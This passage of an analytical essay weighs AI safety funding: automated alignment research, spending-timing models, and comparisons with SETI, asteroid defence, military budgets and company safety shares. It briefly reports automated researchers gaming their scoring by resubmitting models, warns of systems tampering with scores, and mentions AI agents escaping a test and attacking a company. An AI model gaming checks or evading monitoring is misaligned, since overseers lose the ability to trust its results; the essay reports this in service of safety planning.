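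Resolution will spend some of the money on AI models that help with proofs and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, so that it needs fewer people. It argues that leading models have only recently become good enough to make real theoretical progress.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

If AI could do safety research, computing power would replace the scarcest people, and donors can buy it much faster than they can train a mentor. The best evidence for this so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to fix in smaller models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

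Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research and the others' results, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the model. The researchers never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model. For each test, the score was:

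- share of the gap closed = (result after training − result before) ÷ (1 − result before)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests but did nothing on a third would score zero, so a method had to improve results on every test to count. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

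For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a further test kept secret from the automated researchers. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every problem.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, at $150 an hour. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the humans tackled, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five automated researchers for that long costs about $130, while eight hours of one person's time costs $1,200. The $130 excludes the chips for training and the work of building the tests.

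The contest favoured the automated researchers, which could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a result. The best method's score might also partly reflect luck. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison and suggest that people build the tests, AI searches for methods, and people refine what it finds.

Starting an automated researcher with an idea from another eight hours of human thinking didn't improve its results. This doesn't show that human ideas are no longer scarce, because the automated researchers already relied heavily on them. They had all read the human literature and mostly built on it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of one published approach. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

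A more ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This test is more relevant to controlling future systems, but the score covers only the same ten problems.

Monitoring also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, most of which resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became the reported method for any problem. Chen and colleagues warn that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

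The larger difficulty is that many safety problems have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if the AI doing it isn't trying to deceive anyone, because important parts of the work require judgements that people find hard to check. An AI could make the same subtle mistake throughout, people and other AI systems could miss it, and a company could release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, the organisation that relies most openly on partly automated research.

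The work that AI can't do limits how far computing power can replace people. If AI does 60% of a senior researcher's work on each project, she can run 2.5 times as many projects, because each still takes 40% of the time it did before. In the example of 100 researchers, the field could then use $125 million a year instead of $50 million, assuming each project costs the same. A donor can't raise that limit by buying more computing power. A further increase would require better ways to check results, or more people who can check them. This fits what employers told MATS Research, that senior engineers are much better than juniors at spotting bad work by AI.

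### The case for waiting

Donors can invest money that the field can't use well this year and spend it later. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that society should do this with most of what it might spend on AI risk. His two main reasons, given in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, were that we will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now will have grown by then. He compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that a field is worth building only shortly before anyone needs it, and he thought AI was at least a century away. He also worried that if people raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore it before the danger was real.

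In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson accepts one exception, a scenario in which a single small team's AI improves so quickly that within hours to months it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could correct mistakes after that, so safety work would have to be done beforehand. He thinks this scenario is unlikely because innovation mostly consists of many small steps. If AI improves gradually, he expects that law, competition and social norms can control it, as they control companies that are already more powerful than any individual. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he was still asking why others didn't share his view.

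The financial part of his argument depends heavily on the date. At a 5% return after inflation, $1 million grows to about $130 million in 100 years, but only to $1.28 million in five. Waiting five years for 28% more money isn't worth it if that leaves too little time to train people or finish an experiment. His argument about knowledge has also weakened. He wanted researchers to study concrete systems instead of abstract descriptions, and they can now examine real AI agents that have broken out of a test and attacked a company.

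A large effort later can replace a small effort now if the work can be split into independent parts, as when 100 laboratories each test a different model, but not if each discovery depends on the one before. For example, 50 brilliant physicists would not have worked out general relativity 50 times as fast as Einstein did.

### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a single funder starts with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and on influencing how companies and governments develop AI, and invests the rest. The chance that AI turns out well follows an S-shaped curve, so progress raises it little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again later. The table gives the average share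 of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The hard cases with later dates appear as ranges because the paper's text gives several values for them.

| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving | Making AI safe is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The funder should spend fastest on the hard problem if AGI is near and slowest if it is far off. It can't grow much richer in a few years, so if AGI is near it has to try with the money it has. If AGI is decades away, it can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

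Cook and Corlouer estimated that the funders they considered were spending at most 3% a year. In their model, if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is moderately hard, the best plan makes success 39% more likely, in relative terms, than spending a constant 4% a year. If AGI is likely by 2050 and safety is hard, it makes success less than 2% more likely. Spending at the wrong rate is therefore a much more serious mistake when AGI is close.

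The model also allows for a warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder can spend much faster. A year's warning raises the chance of success by 56%. It also raises the best spending rate, even though it might seem a reason to save. This result surprised Cook and Corlouer. In the EA Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a commenter noticed that the heaviest spending starts after the most likely year for AGI. This can make sense if the funder's capital is growing faster than the chance of a late arrival is shrinking, but the commenter reasonably wondered whether it showed a fault in the model. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge other faults, including a crude treatment of research that other people pay for.

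A simpler model gives lower rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* concludes that donors should spend about 3% of their capital a year once the median estimate for AGI's arrival is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* finds that the rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is expected soon. The rates are lower partly because this model values money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making the arrival go well. The model's author says it isn't correct, and suggests only that it may be wrong in ways that don't matter.

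Without an estimate of donors' capital, we can't use either model to tell whether they are spending too slowly. Donors will probably spend between $760 million and $1.78 billion on AI safety in 2026. If they have $4 billion set aside for it, that is 19% to 45% of their capital, as fast as Cook and Corlouer recommend for AGI by 2030. But if they have $40 billion, which is one reading of Muehlhauser's "tens of billions", the same spending is only 2% to 4%. Raising it to 35% would take $14 billion in a year, and a field this short of mentors and managers almost certainly couldn't spend that much well.

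### What shorter forecasts change

Shorter forecasts are a reason to spend sooner, but they also change what to buy. Training students who will need eight years to become senior researchers loses most of its value if AGI arrives in four. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* cites writing detailed plans for using existing safety techniques as an example of work that matters most if AGI is near. Building a safety field in China matters more if AGI is further off, partly because building one takes so long. Forethought also warns that some long-term work can't be put off without some loss, so a funder who prepares only for early AGI will start it too late.

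Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more to an organisation than a dollar in two years, because expansion takes time. Suppose a new group can use $5 million well in its first year and can double in size every year. By its fourth year, it can use $40 million. If it starts two years later, it can use only $10 million in that year, however rich its donors have become. So even a funder who expects to have far more money after the AI companies' share sales may want to pay for managers and mentors now.

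Computing power for automated research is the best spending to delay. If better models halve the cost of a given piece of research every year, $1 million will buy four times as much research in two years, a far better return than any ordinary investment. A funder could therefore spend early on people and reliable tests, and keep part of its budget for automated researchers that can use those tests. The risk is that the same improvements in AI will bring the danger closer before the funder spends the reserve.

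## Comparing with SETI and other fields

Someone who distrusts all these models can compare budgets instead. The argument usually goes like this:

- Field X gets a certain amount of money each year.
- AI risk matters at least as much as whatever field X deals with.
- So AI safety should get at least as much money as field X.

Anyone can check the first premise by adding up budgets. The second is a value judgement, though often an easy one. But the conclusion follows only if field X's budget is about right. Matching a budget that is ten times too large would overfund AI safety too, and matching a tiny one would leave AI safety with almost nothing.

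Some comparisons show only that a sum is small. Puiu (2011), in *Infographic*, protested that a group of radio telescopes was about to close for lack of $2.5 million, which he called "peanuts" for the US government. He recommended a chart that compared the sum with other public and corporate budgets. But the government could have afforded any project that cost $2.5 million, so somebody still had to explain why the telescopes deserved the money.

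### How SETI got its money

The telescopes were for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers look for radio signals and other signs of technology beyond Earth. SETI is a natural comparison for AI safety because nobody has observed an alien civilisation or an AI catastrophe.

The astronomer Frank Drake made the first search in 1960, and NASA joined in on a small scale about a decade later. Wright's *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019) recounts how in 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's programme his "Golden Fleece" award for frivolous public spending and succeeded in ending it. Carl Sagan and others lobbied for its return, and NASA began a much larger search in October 1992. NASA planned to spend $100 million, survey the whole sky by 2010 and look closely at about 1,000 stars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search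 for Signs Of Other Civilizations*.

Congress ended this search within a year. The House had already voted in 1992 to remove the $13.5 million proposed for the next budget. Congressional staff told The Scientist that the problem was the "giggle factor", since a politician could easily get into the news by joking about little green men (*NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*). The programme survived that vote, but in September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan won a last-minute amendment against it. Negotiators from both houses agreed on $1 million for 1994, only to be used to close the programme down (AIP, *Conference Report Language on NASA*, 1993).

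Bryan also told NASA that asking for SETI money again would put the agency's whole budget at risk. Wright found only nine federal grants for actual searches between 1993 and 2019, totaling $4.7 million. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) counts 11 NASA grants from 1994 to 2024, worth 0.0007% of the agency's appropriations. In 2018 some House members proposed $10 million a year (Nextgov, *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens*, 2018), but the proposal did not become law.

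Private donors took over the funding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $25 million to $30 million for the Allen Telescope Array in California, the telescopes in Puiu's protest. The array opened in 2007 with 42 dishes, but the SETI Institute, the non-profit behind it, ran out of money before it could build the hundreds it had planned. In 2011 the institute couldn't afford to keep even those 42 running. Scientific American's *Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Nets Historic Cash Infusion* (2015) reports the next large gift, a $100 million pledge over ten years from the investor Yuri Milner. His project, Breakthrough Listen, bought time on two of the world's largest radio telescopes. Because it was based at the University of California, Berkeley, the SETI Institute had to wait for a large gift of its own. Inside Philanthropy's *A Major Bequest Finally Puts the Search for Extraterrestrial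 Intelligence on Solid Financial Ground* (2023) describes that gift, a $200 million bequest from Franklin Antonio.

| Source of money | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's programme, 1970s to 1993 | About $110 million | $5.5 million |
| Federal grants, 2001–2019 | $4.7 million | $0.26 million |
| Breakthrough Listen, from 2015 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Antonio's bequest, from 2023 | $200 million | $10 million, if the institute spends 5% a year |

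Nobody publishes a current total for SETI spending. *SETI Institute gets $200 million to seek out evidence of alien life* reports that the institute's yearly budget was usually $25 million to $30 million before the bequest. But SETI is only one of the institute's six divisions, and the only one without access to federal funds, its chief executive told Supercluster in *How would you spend $200 million?* Adding the last two rows of the table gives roughly $20 million a year, assuming Breakthrough Listen continues at its old rate and the whole bequest goes to SETI.

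### What the SETI comparison implies

SETI's budget is a poor benchmark for AI safety funding because it was never a measure of what the search is worth. AI safety, at $1.1 billion to $4.4 billion a year, already gets roughly 55 to 220 times as much as SETI, so by this benchmark it needs no more money. People who want a bigger budget would be right to reject that conclusion. In 1992 NASA hoped to spend $13.5 million on SETI in the coming year, but for 1994 it got $1 million. Matching the AI safety budget to SETI's would have meant cutting it by more than 90%, although neither the danger from AI nor the chance of finding aliens had changed.

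The argument also works in reverse. A SETI astronomer could point out that society spends over $1 billion a year to prevent an AI catastrophe that may never happen, and demand the same amount to pursue a discovery that would change our view of the universe. The gap between the two budgets therefore can't show which one is wrong.

Few people seem to have compared AI safety with SETI directly. A commenter on the programmer Bram Cohen's blog did, arguing that the case for contacting aliens multiplies a huge benefit by a tiny chance that any are nearby, while the case for worrying about AI doesn't need a tiny probability. The commenter also thinks it reasonable to refuse money to safety groups that have no clear plan, and says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have little hope of success even with $1 billion. A blog comment carries little authority, but this one distinguishes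 how large the danger is from whether safety groups could use the money well.

Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, connects the fields but does not compare their budgets. In 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky listed the creation of artificial intelligence among the crises that might destroy a civilisation. Charbonneau argues that SETI scientists projected the worries of their own time onto the universe. During the Cold War they expected other civilisations to die in nuclear wars, and now many expect to find AI. People who estimate AI risk could be making a similar mistake, though their worries could be justified even if they are typical of their time.

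People dispute the odds in both AI safety and SETI. Drake's best guess was that 10,000 civilisations exist in our galaxy now. But when reporters asked how likely Breakthrough Listen was to find one within a decade, he said nobody knew enough to answer. The biggest unknown was how long a civilisation keeps sending detectable signals, which could be a few thousand years or many millions.

### What unreliable funding did to SETI

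SETI's history is more useful as a warning about how to fund a field than as a guide to how much it should get. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop, found almost no graduate teaching on the subject and fewer than ten doctorates ever awarded for work on searches. NASA had asked the participants to describe the state of the art, and they replied that scientists would first have to be trained to assess it. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), which Margot co-wrote, says that 25 years without federal money had "largely destroyed" the field's research ecosystem.

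Wright blames some of this on donors, who paid for searches, often outside universities, but gave much less for the students who would run later ones. AI safety's donors have so far avoided that mistake by funding thousands of places in training programmes. But three funders account for 90% of what donors may give in 2026, so many of those trainees could lose their jobs if one of the three withdrew. The Allen array also shows the risk of paying to build something without paying to run it. In 2011 it was short of $2.5 million, at most a tenth of what Allen had given.

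### Why SETI can wait

SETI has no deadline. If another civilisation has been transmitting for a million years, it will probably still be there in 2040. Searching also gets cheaper. The astronomer Dan Werthimer told Scientific American in 2015 that SETI's capabilities were doubling every year as computers, telescopes and receivers improved. If the same money bought twice as much searching each year, $10 million that bought one unit in the first year would buy two in the second and four in the third.

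- $10 million a year for ten years: 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units
- $100 million, all spent in the tenth year: 10 × 512 = 5,120 units

A donor who waited would get five times as much searching for the same money, though this overstates the benefit of waiting because some of the improvements come from people who work on SETI in the meantime. SETI would lose little from a ten-year delay except the chance of an earlier discovery, but a safety programme that started ten years late might start after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

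Searching for alien signals doesn't change what is out there, but AI safety work can lower or raise the risk from AI. Safety researchers also have to keep up with an industry that makes their problem harder every year, which SETI researchers don't. Success would be easier to recognise in SETI, because one confirmed signal would prove that the search had worked. If no AI catastrophe happens, people will still disagree about whether safety spending prevented one.

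### Measuring how much of the sky astronomers have searched

SETI researchers can estimate what share of their task they have finished, which AI safety researchers can't do. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) describes the search as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions. Three give a transmitter's position, and the others are the sensitivity of the search and the signal's frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation (the direction in which its waves vibrate). The haystack includes every transmitter within about 33,000 light years that is at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico and sends a signal at least once a year at a frequency between 10 megahertz and 115 gigahertz.

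They then worked out how much of this volume each large radio search had covered. An early Breakthrough Listen survey of 692 stars covered 3.8 × 10^-19 of it, and all the searches they counted came to 6.0 × 10^-18. To make that easier to picture, they multiplied it by the volume of the oceans:

- 6.0 × 10^-18 × 1.335 × 10^21 litres ≈ 8,000 litres

That is a large hot tub or a small swimming pool of seawater. A 2010 estimate had put the search up to then at a single drinking glass. New surveys explain part of the increase, but Wright and colleagues also defined the haystack differently. The fraction searched depends heavily on the boundaries chosen. In their formula, the volume of the haystack grows with the fifth power of the maximum distance, while the part that a typical survey covers grows with the third power. Cutting the maximum distance to a tenth would therefore make the fraction searched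 about 100 times larger, with no new observations.

Later searches can use the same measure. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describes a new project at the Allen array that searches the part of the sky opposite the Sun. The full survey should cover between 5.1 × 10^-21 and 3.1 × 10^-20 of the haystack, equivalent to about 7 to 41 litres of seawater. This would add at most 0.5% to the 2018 total.

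Margot measures progress by the number of stars instead. His group has searched more than 70,000 stars without finding a signal. Using the same statistics as for years without a catastrophe, he calculates that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years has a transmitter his search could detect. The limit applies only to transmitters that point at Earth all the time and are over 2,000 times as powerful as the Arecibo radar. If they pointed at Earth 1% of the time, the limit would rise to about one star in 160.

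These measurements count effort, not value. *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023) notes that the lack of detections could mean either that the search has barely started or that the galaxy has nothing to find. If there is nothing to find, more searching is worthless. So even when researchers can measure their field's progress, they can't use that measurement alone to set its budget.

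AI safety researchers could usefully copy how SETI researchers check their tools. Margot's group added 10,000 artificial signals to its data, and its software found 94% of them. When the group imitated a method that many other searches use, the software found only 5.7% of the signals whose frequency drifted fastest. Software can therefore miss a signal that the telescope recorded, and a funder who counted only telescope hours would not know. An AI company could test its monitoring in much the same way, by staging escapes by AI agents.

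SETI researchers also compare budgets. Margot points out that missions to look for simple life can cost about $10 billion each, while radio searches are far cheaper and can reach more than a billion times as many targets. That argument holds only if each target is about as likely to have detectable technology as to have simple life. At the launch of Breakthrough Listen, the astronomer Geoff Marcy said he would bet his house that there is single-celled life among the nearest hundred star systems, while Stephen Hawking said that intelligent life might be very rare. If detectable technology is a billion times rarer than microbes, the advantage of reaching more targets disappears.

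### Planetary defence

Planetary defence, which protects Earth from asteroids and comets, also deals with rare catastrophes, but scientists know much more about them than about catastrophes from AI. They can count craters to estimate how often large objects hit, and they can count the asteroids themselves. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, but its progress could be measured against the target. By 2025 it had found a little under half of an estimated 25,000.

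A countable goal also helps a funder decide whether to spend more. If a telescope finds a third of the remaining asteroids every year for the same yearly cost, the cost per asteroid rises by half each year, and NASA can track that increase and decide when to stop. NASA can't tell from the count whether 90% is the right goal, but it can estimate how many asteroids another year of searching would find.

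| | SETI | Planetary defence | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed the event? | No | Yes | Only smaller incidents |
| Can anyone measure how often it happens? | Only an upper limit | Yes | No |
| Measure of progress | Share of the haystack searched | Asteroids found | None that people agree on |
| Can the work change the odds? | No | Yes, by deflecting an asteroid | Yes, in either direction |
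| Does delay matter? | Very little | Somewhat | A great deal if powerful AI is near |
| Main source of money | Donors | Governments | Donors and AI companies |

Chevalier's figure of $3 billion over ten years puts US spending on planetary defence at about $300 million a year, or 1.2% of NASA's 2026 budget of $24.44 billion (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The White House wanted to cut NASA's budget by 24% and its science programmes by 47%, but Congress refused. *A new hope* (Planetary Society, 2026) reports that the final budget keeps NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding dangerous asteroids. Good measurements don't protect a field from politics, though planetary defence is harder to ridicule than SETI because it has a list of known asteroids.

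### The comparison with military spending

Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* makes the most explicit argument from comparison. Lee tells policymakers that the US spends about $800 billion a year on its military, while the world spends about $0.1 billion on AI safety. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety than on its military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills one person in ten.

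- 8% ÷ 8,000 = 0.001%

The government must therefore think that an AI catastrophe of that size has a probability of at most 0.001%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament said 2.1%, and the median AI expert said 12%. Lee adds that if the government sees even a 0.05% chance that it would put the risk at 2% after studying the question, its estimate today can't be lower than 0.05% × 2%, which is 0.001%. To defend its budget, it has to be at least 99.95% sure that the forecasters are wrong.

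The letter's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are less reliable. At the current total of $1.1 billion to $4.4 billion for AI safety, the ratio is between about 180 and 700, and the implied AI risk is 0.01% to 0.04%, still far below the forecasts. The letter also compares worldwide safety spending with one country's military spending, and gives no source for the 8%.

A commenter on the letter raised the more basic objection that a government spending 8,000 times as much on the military has to believe only that the spending helps its goals 8,000 times as much, not that the risk is 8,000 times as large. The commenter added that in a democracy nobody has to believe even that, because military budgets keep the status quo and reward voters in many districts, which makes it easier for politicians to agree on them. Lee accepted that the letter probably wouldn't persuade politicians with such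 motives.

Lee does deal with results, in a footnote, by assuming that 10% more spending would reduce both risks by a similar percentage. In the terms of Jones's short formula, both kinds of spending would be equally effective. An extra dollar removes an amount of risk equal to effectiveness × risk ÷ budget. Two budgets are in balance when that amount is the same for both:

- budget A ÷ budget B = (effectiveness A × risk A) ÷ (effectiveness B × risk B)

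Equal spending per unit of risk is right only if the two kinds of spending are equally effective. Suppose two threats will each kill 1,000 people and a government has $100 million to divide between them. Every doubling of the money prevents 90 deaths from threat A but only 10 from threat B. The letter's rule would give each threat $50 million. Moving $40 million from B to A would prevent 76 more deaths from A and allow 23 more from B, saving 53 lives overall. With $90 million for A and $10 million for B, an extra dollar would prevent the same number of deaths from either threat, although the two threats are still the same size.

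Lee's assumption is also stronger than it looks. If AI safety gets $2.1 billion and a 1% budget increase reduces risk by the same proportion in both fields, then $21 million for AI safety has the same proportional effect as $8 billion for the military. With risks of 2.1% and 8% respectively, each extra dollar for AI safety would have to remove 100 times as much risk as an extra dollar for the military. The letter's conclusion that AI safety is a much better use of money is therefore largely built into its assumption.

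Lee reasonably replies that nobody knows that safety spending is ineffective, and that if there is a 50% chance it works as well as military spending, its expected effectiveness is at least half as high. A gap of thousands of times would then be hard to defend. The table applies this to a military budget of $800 billion, a military risk of 8% and an AI risk of 2.1%.

| Effectiveness of AI safety spending, compared with military spending | AI safety budget in balance with the military's |
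|---|---|
| The same | $210 billion |
| Half | $105 billion |
| A tenth | $21 billion |
| A hundredth | $2.1 billion |

In the last row, current spending on AI safety is about right. Someone who thinks safety money is a tenth as effective as military money should want about ten times as much of it, but nobody has measured the effectiveness of either. All four rows assume that the military budget is correct. If that budget is twice what it should be, every figure in the right-hand column is too high.

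Most of the discussion under the letter was about what the money would buy. One commenter said the military knows how to spend more, by getting more of what it has and developing better equipment, but that it isn't clear how anyone would buy AI safety. Lee answered with a story about a country whose enemies have built swarms of drones that can destroy all its tanks and ships. The country's experts disagree about what to do, and every defence they have tested has failed. Lee thinks the country obviously shouldn't cut its military budget. The commenter replied that "concrete plans translate into a budget" but that determination alone does not.

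Each of them is partly right. The country should pay for experiments, and Lee points out that the first biologists had no idea what modern medicine would look like. But it has nothing to buy in bulk until an experiment works, so for now it needs a research budget rather than the money for a new fleet. When the commenter pressed for plans, Lee suggested better computer security at AI companies, research grants, public education, and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if governments ever had to shut AI systems down. The reserve could require a lot of money, but it would go unspent in most years.

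### What a gap between budgets can reveal

Another commenter called the letter's opening a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending can differ from the ratio of the risks. Lee answered that a large difference still needs an explanation, which is a better and much more modest claim than the one in the letter.

The US government spends about $300 million a year on asteroids. The chance that one destroys all or much of the country is roughly 2.4 in a million per year. The government's AI institute started with up to $10 million. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, or about 0.04% a year. The definitions of catastrophe differ, but on these figures the government spends about 5,000 times as much per unit of risk on asteroids as on its AI institute.

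Donors and AI companies also pay for safety work, which explains part of the gap. Counting all the world's AI safety spending reduces the gap to between 12 and 46 times. An official could explain the rest by arguing that a new telescope is certain to find asteroids, while much AI safety research will produce nothing useful. If she thinks AI safety spending is about a thirtieth as effective as asteroid spending, her two budgets are roughly consistent. If she has never compared their effectiveness, or if the real reason for the gap is that asteroids have had a budget line for decades, she has probably neglected AI safety.

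She could remove the inconsistency by spending more on AI or less on asteroids, but the comparison doesn't show which is better. She needs an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve in each programme to decide, and NASA can give her a fairly good one for a telescope.

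## Deciding how much AI companies should pay

AI companies can afford far more safety work than donors can, and they own the models that researchers most need to study. But most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, and the companies are racing each other. Both facts give them reasons to spend less on safety than everyone else would want.

### Why a race lowers safety spending

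Suppose companies A and B are competing for a market worth $100 billion to the winner. Each has 100 units of computing power and puts either 10 or 30 into safety and the rest into capability research. A company's chance of winning equals its share of the two companies' total capability research. Each company that puts only 10 units into safety adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would kill a million people and destroy the market. The table gives expected earnings in billions of dollars.

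| | B puts 30 into safety | B puts 10 into safety |
|---|---|---|
| A puts 30 into safety | A 50.0, B 50.0 | A 43.3, B 55.7 |
| A puts 10 into safety | A 55.7, B 43.3 | A 49.0, B 49.0 |

If B chooses 30, A does better by cutting to 10, because it then does 90 of the 160 units of capability research and wins 56% of the time. If B chooses 10, A still does better with 10. So both choose 10, and each expects to earn $1 billion less than if both had chosen 30. Everyone else loses much more, since a 2% chance of a million deaths is 20,000 expected deaths, or $200 billion at $10 million a life.

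Ending the race would solve only part of the problem. Suppose A had no rival and could reduce the risk by another half a percentage point for $1 billion. That would protect only $0.5 billion of its expected earnings, so A would not spend the money, even though the lives saved would be worth $50 billion.

Real companies sometimes accept costs for safety. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. We would expect this from the table, since A gives up $5.7 billion by being careful alone.

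### When helping the careful company backfires

A government or donor might try to help the most careful company win, for example by giving it cheap computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that such help can make a disaster more likely.

In their model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β
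- safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is safety ÷ (1 + safety), and every company loses something if a disaster happens. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the point at which no company would gain by changing its choices.

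In this model, a company can be careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a company that is much more careful than its rival is better than subsidising the rival. But subsidising a company that is only somewhat more careful often lowers safety.

Jensen and colleagues explain a similar reversal for companies that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The less careful company reacts more strongly to competition. If its careful rival gets a subsidy, the less careful company cuts safety to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up the difference. If the less careful company gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead and can put more into safety, while the careful company doesn't cut safety much. In one set of results, one company thought a disaster would be twice as bad as the other did, and the subsidy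 halved the price of computing power. Subsidising the less careful company was then safer no matter how strongly safety and performance conflicted. With other settings, subsidising the careful company was safer when they conflicted strongly.

Total risk can rise even when a subsidy makes one company safer. In a made-up example, a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival has a 5% chance, so the total risk is 6.9%. If a subsidy lowers the careful company's risk to 1.5%, but the rival cuts corners and its risk rises to 7%, the total risk rises to 8.4%.

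A large enough subsidy avoids this by giving one company such a lead that the others can hardly compete. That company can then spend freely on safety, unless it also wants to build advanced AI quickly for its own sake. The drawback is that one company would dominate a very powerful technology.

Jensen and colleagues got these results from computer runs at selected settings and did not prove them. In their model, companies choose only once and value safety only because a disaster would hurt them. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that backing the "safer" company always helps, but we can't use it to predict what a subsidy to a particular company would do. It applies best to support that a company can use for anything, such as investment or cheap chips. Money for safety research alone is less likely to start a race, though the company could respond by moving its own chips from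 safety to capability research.

### What share of research should go to safety

A government could ask all AI companies to spend a minimum share on safety instead of choosing which company to help. Gan cites the two best-known figures. In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years.

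OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of today's total is only 1.25% of the total four years later.

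| | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors' proposal, 2024 | At least 33% | AI research budgets |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Computing power for AI research |
| Estimate for the whole field | 1–3% | AI publications |

The measured shares are far below the proposed ones, but the four figures measure different things. "Ethical use" covers work that has little to do with catastrophe, so a company could reach a third while spending much less than that on AI safety as defined here. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's 6% includes work on making models behave as intended, understanding how they work internally and evaluating them. Gan notes that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels.

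The publication estimate includes universities, and many AI papers are about uses such as reading medical scans, so a low share of safety papers is weak evidence about the companies. Counting only companies' own papers can also mislead, because companies choose what to publish. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear decline in safety's share of Anthropic's publications, but its author concedes that the company may simply have started to publish more about products such as Claude Code. A company that keeps its capability research secret could also appear to focus heavily on safety.

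The gap between the proposals and current practice is large in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $11.9 billion a year. If the 6% applies to all of that, safety gets about $0.7 billion a year. A 20% share would be $2.4 billion and a third would be $4 billion. Reaching a third would take about $3.2 billion more a year, nearly twice the most that all donors may give in 2026.

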